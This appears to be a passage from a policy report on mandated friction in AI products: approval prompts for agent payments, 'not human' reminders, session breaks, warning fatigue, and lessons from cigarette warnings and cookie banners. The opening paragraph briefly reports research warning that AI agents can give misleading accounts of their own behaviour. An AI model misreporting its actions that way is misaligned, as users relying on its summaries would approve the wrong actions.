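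A duty to seek approval should therefore cover actions that are costly or hard to undo, such as payments, deletions and messages to other people, but not routine steps. The request must also show the action itself, including the recipient, the amount or the file names. Mitchell and colleagues warn that agents can give misleading accounts of their own behaviour, so even an attentive user who saw only the agent's summary could approve the wrong action.

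## Choosing a feature: repeated reminders and session breaks

A timed reminder depends only on the clock, so it is easy to build. Legislators expect it to make users less attached to a chatbot, by reminding them that it is a machine, and to break up long sessions. There is little evidence that reminders weaken attachment. Interruptions have reduced the use of other kinds of app, but reminders at the three-hour interval set in several state laws don't reach people who use a chatbot often but briefly.

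### Telling users that the chatbot is not human

In February 2026, Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, published an opinion paper arguing against assuming that such reminders work. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they cite several studies in which people in relationships with chatbots became strongly attached even though they knew the chatbots weren't human.

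They also argue that reminders could strengthen attachment. People confide in a chatbot because it won't judge them or gossip, and confiding tends to make people feel closer. One Replika user in *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026) found it easier to open up because "she's just a bot, so she's not going to judge you". In *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026), people who saw AI as clearly non-human but felt it followed their thinking had about 11 times the baseline group's odds of confiding deeply. That is a correlation, and confiding may have made people feel better understood. But if users already know they are talking to a machine, another reminder shouldn't make them much more willing to confide.

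The more serious worry is that reminders could cause distress. Some people feel supported by a chatbot but sad that it isn't human, and a reminder could make a lonely person feel lonelier. Interviewed by Higley (2026) for *Ask the expert*, Campos-Castillo warned that in extreme cases a reminder might increase the risk of suicide, if a user came to think of death as a way to join the companion. She and Laestadius cite a young person's final message that expressed such a wish. The possible risk is a reason for care with vulnerable users, but the message doesn't show that a reminder contributed to the death, or how often reminders cause distress.

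Experiments have found little effect in either direction. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, a banner telling people that a flattering chatbot was not human made no significant difference to their willingness to use it again. A warning about flattery reduced that willingness slightly, by 0.15 standard deviations, but people felt just as understood and cared for. Participants had only one short conversation, so these results can't show how a reminder affects an attachment built up over months.

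Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, had 46 people chat for 15 minutes with a Replika companion called Jackie. Half had read that Jackie had a deep mind and emotions, and half that it had neither. The first group thought Jackie somewhat better suited to companionship based on feeling in step with someone, but no better at inspiring or fulfilling them. What people hear about a chatbot's mind may therefore affect how close to it they expect to feel, which gives some support to reminders. But no group read neither description, so the experiment can't show whether denying that Jackie had a mind made it seem less suited to such companionship or claiming that it had one made it seem more suited.

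Banks and Li doubt that repeated reminders achieve much, because their participants were already sceptical of AI companionship. But only two of the 46 regularly used a companion, so the study is weak evidence about the people the laws are meant to protect. *CompanionSim* (2026), a project on synthetic data about relationships with AI, found that chatbots' statements about being AI were associated with slightly lower ratings for humanlikeness and likability. That doesn't show that the statements lowered the ratings, or that users became less dependent.

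### The case for reminding people anyway

Researchers quoted in UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) say that some users don't realise chatbots aren't real, and that reminders within the chat could help them. The American Psychological Association also encourages developers to build in regular reminders, according to The State News' *AI companion chatbots regulations are being reevaluated as they expand* (2026). *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps, argues that a single warning is not enough for products designed to encourage long, frequent and intimate conversations. This is a fair objection to relying on one warning, but it doesn't show that repeated warnings would work.

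Other supporters want a different message. Oduro (2026), in *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms*, reports that people who used chatbots for emotional support knew they were talking to a chatbot. She therefore recommends regular notices that explain the system's limits, the risks to mental health and the signs of dependence.

Oduro wants these notices to appear during emotionally heavy exchanges. Frei and Sparzynski (2025), in *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won’t Protect Users From AI Companions*, suggest that lawmakers consider limiting reminders to emotional or intimate conversations. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear that reminders could do the most harm at these moments, and they want research into when to send them and when to pause them. A trial that varied the timing could test both views. Until one is done, a regulator should not require a "not human" message in the middle of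 a conversation about loneliness or despair, where a referral to human help would be more useful.

A field study gives some idea of how people respond to notices triggered by what a chatbot says. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 frequent users of ChatGPT and Claude a browser extension that used a second model to check each reply for problems such as invented facts, flattery and claims to human feelings. The extension recorded problems silently for the first week and displayed them during the second, when it flagged 43.9% of replies.

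Almost all participants said the tool made them more aware of possible harms, but their behaviour changed little. They asked for sources, checked a claim or challenged the chatbot after 8.7% of flagged replies when the flags were hidden and 10.8% when they were visible, a difference that was not significant. They also reported seeking alternative viewpoints less often in the second week. One participant felt more comfortable trusting replies without a flag, so warnings on some replies can increase trust in the rest.

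Flags about human-like claims, the closest to a "not human" reminder, were among the least popular. Participants rated 57.6% of them unhelpful, compared with 20.1% of flags about overconfidence. Participants earned a bonus for rating the flags, so ordinary users would probably give them less attention.

### Breaking up long sessions

In research by OpenAI on emotional use of ChatGPT, extended daily use correlated with worse outcomes, though this may be because unhappy people use chatbots more. The finding led safety researchers to suggest prompting people in very long sessions to take a break. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an article on MIT Media Lab's site, reports that some people at the company thought the study too small and poorly designed, and that the idea lapsed for months.

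OpenAI introduced "gentle reminders during long sessions" in August 2025 and said it would keep adjusting when and how they appeared (9to5Mac, 2025). It also said it judged success by whether people came back rather than how long they stayed. If a reminder led users to take an hour's break and they returned that evening, it would not hurt that measure, so a firm could accept such reminders without wanting people to use the product less overall.

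Results from other products vary widely. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) describes a six-week field experiment with One Sec, an app that makes people wait briefly before another app opens and lets them change their minds. The 280 participants opened the apps 57% less often. Anyone who installs One Sec presumably wants to cut down, so a compulsory version might achieve less. The same paper describes a study of smartwatch prompts in which screen time fell at first, but the effect faded over two weeks.

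Gambling provides a much larger test of a message that interrupts a long session. *Testing Normative and Self-Appraisal Feedback in an Online Slot-Machine Pop-Up in a Real-World Setting* (Auer and Griffiths, 2015) compared two messages that appeared after 1,000 consecutive games, using 800,000 sessions for each. A plain message led 0.67% of the players who saw it to stop. A second message, which also told players that few people play for so long, among other things, led 1.39% to stop. The added text roughly doubled the share who stopped, but more than 98% of players kept playing after either message.

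A forced break can't be ignored in this way, but it may not reduce the desire to continue. In *Breaks in Play* (2016), Blaszczynski and colleagues interrupted students' games of computer blackjack and found more craving to gamble after an eight-minute break than after a three-minute break or none. Craving doesn't always lead to further gambling, and the finding may not apply to conversations with an AI assistant. Still, California's SB 1119 will limit children's sessions to an hour without setting a minimum break, and a break of a few minutes might leave a teenager keener to return.

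### How repetition wears a warning out

Habituation is the loss of attention to a message seen repeatedly. Web browsers and hospital software have shown warnings for much longer than chatbots have. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded how people responded to more than 25 million browser warnings. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs and colleagues, 2006) reviewed studies of alerts about risks such as drug interactions. The table compares their figures with those for the gambling messages.

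| Message | Share of cases in which people carried on |
|---|---|
| Firefox, malware and phishing | About 10% |
| Chrome, malware and phishing | About 25% |
| Firefox, untrusted connection | About 33% |
| Chrome, untrusted connection | 70.2% |
| Drug safety alerts | 49% to 96% |
| Gambling, plain message | 99.3% |
| Gambling, enhanced message | 98.6% |

These rates don't measure habituation directly. A doctor may override an alert because the patient has taken both drugs safely for years, and many warnings about untrusted connections are false alarms. But people also learn from false alarms to expect that the next warning won't matter. A "not human" reminder is always true, but it is as uninformative as a false alarm for most users because they already know they are talking to an AI.

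Studies that follow people over time show the decline more clearly. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance and colleagues, 2018), people installed phone apps over three weeks and saw warnings about the permissions that some apps requested. They heeded the warnings much less as the weeks went on, but the decline was smaller when the warnings changed in appearance. A rule that fixed a reminder's exact wording and design would therefore prohibit one of the few known remedies.

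Showing fewer messages also helps. *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue…* (Ancker et al., 2017) reports that American clinicians' likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder during a patient's visit. Repeating the same reminder lowered it further. Less frequent warnings may also help explain the gap between Firefox and Chrome. By default, Firefox remembered when a user had accepted an untrusted connection, while Chrome repeated the warning, though the designs differed in other ways too.

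*Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno et al., 2009) compared two hospitals, one of which sorted alerts by severity and interrupted doctors only for the more serious ones. Doctors at that hospital accepted 29% of alerts, compared with 10% at the other. They accepted all of the most severe alerts, compared with 34% at the other hospital, because the software blocked them from proceeding otherwise, which goes beyond friction. A required action that leaves people free to continue is less dependable. In the experiment on manipulative chatbots, compulsory typed replies brought no clear benefit.

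Reminders every three hours are infrequent by these standards, but a regular user could still see hundreds a year. A New Yorker who talks to an AI companion for three and a half hours every day would see one notice at the start and another three hours later, or about 730 a year with the same message.

### What a three-hour clock counts

Suppose one person has six 20-minute sessions with a companion chatbot between 8 a.m. and 10 p.m., for a total of two hours, and another talks to it for three and a half hours without stopping. If the chatbot must give reminders every three hours, the number each person gets depends on how the operator counts time.

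| How the clock works | Six 20-minute sessions | One session of 3.5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Restarts with each session | None | 1 a day |
| Adds up use within a day | None | 1 a day |
| Adds up use across days | 2 every 3 days | 7 every 6 days |
| Runs from the first message to the last, including gaps | Up to 4 a day | 1 a day |

The first user never reaches three hours, whether the clock restarts with each session or counts the day's sessions together. A shorter interval would make a difference only if the sessions were counted together. Washington's hourly reminder for minors would then appear twice a day.

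New York's companion law and California's SB 243 both require the three-hour notice for "continuing" interactions, but neither defines how long a break must be to end an interaction. An operator could reasonably restart the three-hour count whenever the user returns. New York also requires a notice at the start of an interaction, but no more than once a day, so the first user would see one notice across six sessions. China's draft counted two hours of continuous use, so it would not cover this user either. SB 1119's daily limit for children does add sessions together, and would take effect just as the sixth session ended.

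Session length may also be the wrong thing for the laws to measure. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, those who considered themselves dependent on AI reported using chatbots several times a day. Frequency of use and changes in use over time seemed to be better signs of dependence than session length. The study relied on self-reports, and someone who opens a chatbot six times a day may just be using it for work. Even so, a timer that restarts with each session would almost certainly miss frequent use spread across the day.

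For companion chatbots, a regulator could instead require operators to show users their total time and number of visits for the day. Users may not know these figures, which would change from day to day. However, an operator could not add up the visits of someone who uses a chatbot without an account and switches devices. A short pause on opening the app, as in One Sec, would reach the frequent user six times a day, but it should be optional for adults until someone has tested it on a chatbot.

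## Learning from cigarette warnings, cookie banners and dark-pattern law

Regulators have decades of experience with warnings and compulsory choices on other products. Picture warnings on cigarette packs led more smokers to try to quit, though country-level studies have had mixed results on whether fewer people smoked as a result. Cookie banners did much worse, because the law required consent but left the design of the question to firms that profited from a "yes". Dark-pattern law instead restricts friction, banning delays and extra steps that stop customers from doing what they want.

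### Cigarette warnings

A 1965 US law set the exact wording of the first cigarette warning, "Caution: Cigarette smoking may be hazardous to your health", and put it in small print on one side of the pack. In 1981 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, concluded that the message was overexposed, outdated and abstract, according to *Young Adults’ Perceptions of Cigarette Warning Labels in the United States*. Congress replaced it in 1984 with four rotating messages, one of which names lung cancer, heart disease and emphysema. Since then, lawsuits by tobacco companies have repeatedly delayed a switch to picture warnings.

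Canada has revised its warnings more often. In 2001 it became the first country to require pictures, and in 2012 it enlarged them from half to three quarters of the front and back of the pack. It introduced plain packaging in 2020, then new pictures and a warning on each cigarette in 2024. *Evaluating early implementation of the innovative Canadian policy of cigarette stick warnings* states that warnings of every size and content lose their effect with repeated exposure, which is a reason to keep revising them.

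Tobacco companies could not alter the warning, but they controlled the rest of the pack. Colours and words such as "light" suggested a milder product, and research found that a pack's imagery affects how smokers rate the taste. Governments responded by banning misleading descriptions, and several removed branding altogether. An AI provider has even more control over what surrounds a warning. If a law fixes one sentence under the text box, the provider can still make every answer above it sound confident.

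*Pictorial cigarette pack warnings*, a meta-analysis of experiments, found that pictures beat text on 20 of 25 outcomes, but it called for more research on whether people smoked less. *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior* (Brewer, Hall and colleagues, 2016) tested this with 2,149 smokers in California and North Carolina. For four weeks, the smokers brought in their cigarettes and staff stuck warnings on the packs. Half got the existing American text on the side, and the others got a picture and a newer text across the top half of the front and back. In the picture group, 40% tried to quit for at least a day, compared with 34% in the text group. At the end, 5.7% of the picture group and 3.8% of the text group had not smoked for a week.

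Smokers reported these results themselves, and four weeks is too short to show whether the effect lasts. The picture warnings were also larger and better placed than the text warnings, so the pictures may not explain the whole effect. This hardly matters to a regulator, which can require pictures, larger warnings and better placement together.

In *Little Cigar and Cigarillo Graphic Health Warnings and Quitting Behaviors*, a newer trial, about 40% of people who saw picture warnings reported trying to quit, compared with about 30% of those who saw text warnings and about 30% of those who saw no warning. The text warning apparently didn't lead more people to try to quit, so a line of text under a chatbot's answers may also have little effect.

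*Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers' Cognitions* (Strong, Pierce and colleagues, 2021) found no effect on smoking in a three-month trial of 357 daily smokers who were not ready to quit. Smokers given packs with pictures thought about quitting more often. But by the end, 5.5% of them had given up for 30 days, compared with 4.7% of those given ordinary packs, and both groups had cut down by about two cigarettes a day. With fewer than 120 people in each of these groups, the trial could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Brewer and colleagues found.

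Population studies can show whether small effects add up. *Global Evidence on the Association between Cigarette Graphic Warning Labels and Cigarette…* (Ngo, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) compared smoking rates in 63 countries between 2007 and 2014. Its summary links picture warnings to a fall of 0.9 to 3 percentage points in the share of adults who smoke, but none of the estimates was statistically significant. The most demanding analysis, which compared each country with itself over time, estimated a fall of only 0.1 points.

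That does not contradict the trial. About a quarter of adults in these countries smoked. If pictures led an extra 1.9% of smokers to quit for good, which is an optimistic reading of the trial, the share of adults who smoke would fall by about half a percentage point. The margin of error in the most demanding analysis is almost one percentage point either way, so the study could not have detected such a fall.

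Studies of Canada conflict more directly. Huang and colleagues, cited by Ngo and colleagues, found that picture warnings significantly reduced smoking there and estimated that such warnings would have cut American smoking rates by 12% to 20%. *Shock and awe or incentive-compatible harm reduction?* (Irvine and Nguyen, 2021) used monthly shipments of cigarettes to Canadian retailers and found no clear effect. Picture warnings seem to make more smokers try to quit, but their effect on the number of smokers is uncertain and probably modest. Price is a more dependable tool. In the study by Ngo and colleagues, a 10% price increase was associated with a fall of about 3.5% to 4% in the number of cigarettes people smoked, and this result held up in every analysis.

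Even this modest success came in unusually favourable conditions. The warning concerns one product and a harm that scientists no longer dispute. A smoker who heeds it gives up some pleasure, but most smokers say they want to quit, and practically all would be healthier if they did. People who heed a general warning about AI errors lose more, because most of the answers it makes them doubt are right.

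One result from the cigarette research is more encouraging for AI warnings. The pictures in the trial by Brewer and colleagues did not change smokers' beliefs about their risk of harm, but made them think and talk about the harm more often. A warning can therefore change what people do without telling them anything new, which weakens the objection that reminders are pointless because chatbot users already know they are talking to a machine. However, the pictures also frightened people, and it is hard to imagine a picture that would make people afraid of a wrong date or a bad line of code.

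### Cookie banners

A cookie is a small file that lets a website, or an advertising company working with it, recognise a visitor's browser. A 2009 amendment to the EU's ePrivacy Directive requires sites to obtain consent before storing cookies they do not need to function. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) raised the standard in 2018 by requiring consent to be freely given, specific, informed and shown by a clear action.

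Both laws set the required result and, like a performance standard, left the design to firms, so neither prescribes a banner. But they didn't provide for regular measurement of whether visitors understood what they were agreeing to. Each site had to ask separately, and sites that sold targeted advertising earned more when visitors accepted. These sites therefore had a commercial reason to show a bright "accept" button and put the option to refuse on another page. Many sites bought ready-made banners, and some vendors advertised how many visitors their designs got to accept.

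Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, tested banner designs on more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. People were most likely to respond to a notice in the lower left part of the screen. More visitors accepted tracking when the only options were to accept or decline than when they could choose by category or company. Highlighting the "accept" button or ticking boxes in advance also had a large effect, and wording had a smaller one. The researchers estimated that fewer than 0.1% of visitors would actively agree to third-party tracking if every box started unticked. Many visitors ignored the notice, so the other 99.9% can't all be counted as having considered tracking and rejected it.

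*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined 680 popular British websites that used consent banners from the five leading vendors. It checked for three minimum conditions: consent required a clear action, refusing was as easy as accepting, and no optional boxes were already ticked. Only 11.8% of the sites met all three. In an experiment with 40 people, removing the "reject" button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Interrupting people with a notice that blocked the page, instead of placing it at the edge, did not change how often they consented.

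Authorities enforced the rules slowly. The EU's highest court ruled in 2019 that a pre-ticked box was not valid consent. In January 2022 France's data protection authority announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook, because users could accept cookies with one click but needed several to refuse. Google added a "reject all" button in Europe a few months later. The same authority fined Google another €325 million in September 2025, partly over how it obtained consent to advertising cookies when people created accounts. A regulator can make a firm fix one screen, but the firm may still have the same incentive and can exploit another.

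The European Commission now wants people to see fewer cookie banners. Its Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would exempt some low-risk uses, such as measuring a site's own audience, from consent requirements and require a one-click way to refuse. After a refusal, a site could not ask again for six months. Browsers would eventually send each person's choice automatically, though news publishers, many of which depend on advertising, would not have to follow it. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which contains the Digital Fairness Act, a companion directive would also amend the ePrivacy Directive.

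A one-time choice would suit AI assistants too. Users who wanted counter-arguments, or a reminder to check medical answers, could set this on their phone or browser, and every assistant would have to follow it. They would not have to answer a new set of questions from each provider, but people who never open the settings would not benefit.

Badly designed friction can also weaken support for the law behind it. Domínguez de Olazábal argues that companies made cookie consent difficult to navigate, and that people's frustration then became an argument against privacy law. She fears the same outcome for the off switch that the Digital Fairness Act would require for addictive features. As an adviser to a digital rights group, she puts most of the blame on companies, but legislators also chose a rule under which every site would ask the same question.

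### When friction serves the firm

A dark pattern is an interface design that deceives users or pushes them into choices they would not otherwise make. Obstruction is a common kind, in which a firm adds steps to discourage customers from doing something they want to do. The European Commission says that more than 80% of popular shopping sites and apps use manipulative tactics, which cost consumers about €10.3 billion a year (Kitson, 2026, *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics*).

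*Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) measured how well dark patterns work by offering Americans a dubious data protection plan. With a neutral choice, 11% accepted it. Mild dark patterns raised the figure to 26%, and aggressive ones to 42%. In the aggressive version, people who tried to decline had to sit through timed screens about identity theft. Some advocates of deliberate friction recommend a compulsory delay with relevant information, but here it helped wear people down until they accepted something they didn't want.

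The largest recent American dark-pattern settlement concerned obstruction. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the FTC's claims about its Prime subscription service, including a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million customers. The FTC alleged that people could join with one or two clicks, sometimes without realising it, but had to get through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options to cancel. Amazon employees called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long epic poem. Amazon admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to provide a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel.

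The American law behind the case, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, requires "simple mechanisms" for stopping recurring charges. It doesn't specify a number of clicks, so people can disagree about what counts as simple, but an investigator can still compare the steps for joining with the steps for leaving.

In the EU, Article 25 of the Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise distort their choices. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram made users take unnecessary steps to report illegal content. But Article 25 covers only platforms such as social networks and marketplaces, so it probably doesn't apply to an ordinary chatbot. It also excludes practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers, including many subscription traps and cookie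 banners.

Article 10 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would fill these gaps with a similar ban for every business that deals with consumers through an online interface, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog explains. It would also blacklist ten designs, making them illegal in all circumstances. They include false claims that stock is running out, extras ticked in advance, nagging pop-ups and deliberately complicated ways to refuse. A regulator would not have to prove that a blacklisted design had misled anyone, and the Commission could add designs to the list without new legislation.

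Sibony and colleagues describe Article 29 as a ban on any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the act's chapter on digital fairness. If a chatbot provider supplied the required off switch but buried it under six menus, or showed an alarming message every time someone used it, the provider could break Article 29 even though the switch worked. Cookie law would have benefited from such a clause. Article 29 protects only the duties in its own chapter, so a friction mandate in another law would need its own version.

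### The same delay in different places

Suppose an assistant makes a user wait ten seconds and confirm before it continues. Whether this protects the user depends largely on what the user is trying to do.

| What the user is doing | Who gains if the user gives up | What the pause probably is |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling a paid plan | The provider | Obstruction |
| Moving saved chats to a rival assistant | The provider | Obstruction, unless there is a real security risk |
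| Letting an agent buy a non-refundable ticket | The user, if the details are wrong | Protection |
| Starting a third hour with a companion chatbot | The user, if the session is doing harm | Protection |

Protective friction gives users a chance to avoid a mistake, and the firm usually gains nothing if they stop. Obstruction slows users who are trying to leave, say no or switch to a competitor, so the firm gains when they give up.

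Purpose is harder to establish than direction, because a firm can describe almost any obstacle as a safety measure. Apple planned a full-screen warning for people who followed links from iPhone apps to buy things on other websites. Such a warning is reasonable in principle, but in April 2025 an American judge found Apple in contempt of an earlier order, citing, among other evidence, internal messages in which employees discussed making the warning sound scary. Regulators won't always have such messages. They can more easily ask who benefits when a user gives up, and compare the number of steps in each direction.

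Judging friction by its direction alone can also mislead. A provider might impose a delay on free users and sell a subscription that removes it. The delay would look protective, since it slows people before they rely on an answer, but it would also give them a reason to subscribe. A rule could prevent this by requiring the same protection on free and paid plans.

Bans on dark patterns could also prohibit useful friction by accident. The EU's blacklist includes repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and an assistant that kept asking "are you sure?" before a risky payment might seem to fall under it. Asking once, with the amount and recipient on the screen, should be legally safer. Regulators that require friction should state in the rule that the required step is lawful, provided the firm adds nothing that makes it longer or steers the user towards an option that earns the firm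 money.

### Whether disclosure works at all

The American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think regulators should mostly give up on disclosure. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) and a later book, they argue that it is one of the most common forms of regulation and one of the least successful. Legislators see a problem and require firms to tell people about it. These laws pass easily because they cost the government little and offend few people, and when one fails, legislators usually respond by requiring more disclosure. But people already face more terms, labels and warnings than they could read, many of them hard to understand, and each new one leaves less attention for the rest.

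New York's accuracy warning for AI fits this account, since the legislature passed it almost unanimously although fixed notices have had little effect in the larger experiments. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also reject the usual remedy of shorter, simpler disclosures, because leaving details off a form doesn't make the decision itself any simpler. Their objection applies to a confidence figure on a long medical answer, where one number might cover both a correct diagnosis and a wrong dose.

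Their argument is weaker against friction that requires little reading, such as a prompt showing that an agent is about to pay £1,800. The best reply, though, is that disclosure can change firms even when few customers read it, because a manufacturer that has to print an embarrassing number has a reason to improve it. *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors and Industry Practices* (Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues, 2019) found that labelling was associated with a 64% fall in the artificial trans fat in products. Bad publicity about trans fat was pushing manufacturers the same way, so labels may not explain the whole fall.

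This reply doesn't justify a notice that an assistant can make mistakes. The notice is the same for every product, so a provider can't improve it by building a better assistant. A published error rate on a standard set of questions would differ between providers, and hospitals, schools and journalists could compare the figures even if ordinary users never looked at them.

### What separates the successes from the failures

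Cigarette warnings and cookie banners differed mainly in whether the rule pushed nearly everyone the right way, how much of the design the firm controlled, and whether outsiders could check it. Firms' incentives don't explain the different results, because tobacco companies had at least as much reason to weaken warnings as websites had to weaken consent.

| Condition | Cigarette pictures | Cookie banners | Easy-cancellation rules | General-purpose assistant |
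|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule pushes nearly everyone the right way | Yes | No, people differ about tracking | Yes, the customer has already decided to leave | No, most answers are right |
| The firm can't easily weaken the design | Yes, the law fixes the words, picture and size | No | Partly, since firms can argue about what is "simple" | Only for a fixed notice or a specified step |
| An outsider can check compliance quickly | Yes | Yes, but authorities acted slowly | Yes, by counting steps | For a notice, yes; for whether warnings fall on the wrong answers, no |
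| Authorities update the rule | Often in Canada, rarely in the US | Slowly | Through court cases and, in the EU proposal, the blacklist | Too early to say, and models change within months |

The evidence on cancellation rules is thinner than the evidence on cigarette warnings. Most of it is refunds and redesigned screens, and little of it shows what customers did afterwards.

Of the features a law could require in a general-purpose assistant, a fixed notice best meets these conditions but is the least likely to help. Uncertainty displays and counter-arguments could help more, but the provider's model generates new ones for each answer. The provider therefore has even more control over them than a website has over its cookie banner, and an inspector can't judge them by looking at one screen.

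A confirmation request before an agent makes a large or irreversible payment meets the conditions much better. It delays a user whose order is correct by only a few seconds. The law can specify what the request must show, and an inspector can check compliance by asking the agent to buy something.

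## Working out where friction is worth its cost

Asking someone to confirm an £1,800 payment is easy to justify, because it takes a few seconds and can prevent a large loss. For most other friction, a regulator has to estimate how often it stops a harmful mistake, then set that against the time it takes and the good answers it leads people to reject. A formula can combine these:

Net benefit per showing = p × a × r × L − c − (1 − p) × u × G

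The table defines the terms and works through three cases. The figures are invented to illustrate the method.

| Term | Meaning | Medication question | Trivial question | Medication question, better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the answer is wrong | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| a | Share of wrong answers users would accept | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| r | Share of those that the friction stops | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
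| L | Loss from acting on a wrong answer | $200 | $1 | $200 |
| c | Cost of the user's time | $0.10 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| u | Added share of right answers that users reject | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| G | Loss from rejecting a right answer | $20 | $0.50 | $20 |
| | **Net benefit per showing** | **+$1.12** | **−$0.10** | **−$0.34** |

In the first case, friction stops a harmful mistake in 8 of every 1,000 showings (0.05 × 0.8 × 0.2). At $200 per mistake, that prevents an average of $1.60 in harm per showing. Each showing takes about 12 seconds of the user's time, worth 10 cents at $30 an hour, and the extra rejections of right answers cost another 38 cents. In the second case, such as a question about a film's running time, the same feature prevents less than a cent's worth of harm and still takes 12 seconds.

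The first result holds even with less generous guesses about people's behaviour. The experiment with photographs of meals implies an r of about 0.25 and a u of about 0.05, which would still give a gain of 95 cents. L is much harder to estimate. An average of $200 could mean that most mistakes do no harm and one in 10,000 causes a $2 million injury, and a regulator would rarely have enough cases to measure that rate.

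Small errors in the calculation matter because so many people use these products. According to *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), OpenAI reports that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. Showing each of them one prompt a week would produce a gain of about $258 million a week if every question were like the first case, or a loss of about $23 million if every question were like the second.

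### What changes as models improve

The third case is the same medication question with a model that makes a tenth as many errors, and the friction now does more harm than good. Setting the net benefit to zero gives the error rate at which that happens:

p* = (c + u × G) / (a × r × L + u × G) = 0.50 / 32.40 ≈ 1.5%

A rule that made sense at a 5% error rate would therefore become harmful once the rate fell below 1.5%. Even if the prompt took no time, the third case would lose 24 cents, because people would still reject some right answers.

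Friction may also stop a smaller share of errors when errors are rarer. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people missed a larger share of target images when targets were less common. In one condition with 10% targets, individuals missed more than half of them. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon, which found that employers must pay supervisors more to stay vigilant as an AI becomes more accurate. People in the labeling study also raised fewer false alarms when targets were rare, so u may fall along with r. But if both fell to nearly zero, the user would still lose the 12 seconds.

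However, people may trust a better model with more important tasks, which raises L. At an error rate of 0.5%, the medication prompt would pay for itself again if the average loss exceeded about $620, all else equal. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of checking it, which pushes firms to use AI output unchecked while hidden risks build up. Total harm can also grow because people use AI more. If the error rate halves while use triples, the number of errors rises by half. That might justify other measures, but it doesn't make each prompt more valuable.

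A better response to falling error rates is to show friction only on doubtful answers. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) calls this selective friction. In its version, the user always sees the prediction, with a yellow flag if the model is uncertain about it. Suppose the better model in the third case flagged 10% of its answers and those contained half of its errors. The flagged answers would be wrong 2.5% of the time, and friction on them would gain 31 cents per showing. Over 1,000 answers, that would gain $31, while the same friction on every answer would lose $338. The method fails if the model can't identify its doubtful answers, which remains a problem, especially on logic questions.

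Making answers easier to check helps too. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who receives an AI draft and decides how long to spend looking for errors. In its example, an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten minutes to repair, but ten hours to fix if the worker misses it. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. Above that rate, an ideal worker checks just enough to bring the share of drafts with missed errors down to 0.85%, however good the model is. A better model therefore saves time but doesn't reduce missed errors until it is good enough that the worker can stop checking.

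Halving the time it takes to find an error would cut that figure to about 0.42%. This is another reason to prefer a link to the relevant sentence of a source over a mandatory delay.

The model also suggests that, where errors are fairly common, workers lose less time by overestimating the error rate than by underestimating it. A worker who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are can lose 33.5 minutes per task, including time spent later on errors that slipped through. One who thinks they are ten times more common loses only about seven minutes. When errors are so rare that checking takes more time than it saves, only overestimating them wastes time.

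### When doubting the machine costs more

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3. The researchers first marked several more of its answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the experts' solutions. Anyone who had trusted the expert in those cases would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. A physicist who redid every calculation might spend 50 days to catch one error, and could introduce new ones.

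Despite this result, people still have reason to check AI's work in physics. On the same problems, Claude Opus 5.5 got 46 right and GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, got 21, and error rates across models ranged from 2% to 58%. GPT-6 Astra's score fell to 46 without web search. A rule that set the amount of friction by subject alone would not account for these differences between models and tools.

The kind of task matters just as much. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to carry out 56 whole research projects, including the literature review, the plan, the work itself and a paper. It tested 22 models, among them GPT-6 Astra, and none passed more than 46 of its 168 attempts in any configuration, though failing one essential requirement was enough to fail an attempt. Reviewers blamed weak reasoning and limited expert intuition more than gaps in knowledge. A physicist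 could therefore reasonably accept a calculation from GPT-6 Astra but should read a whole paper by it sceptically.

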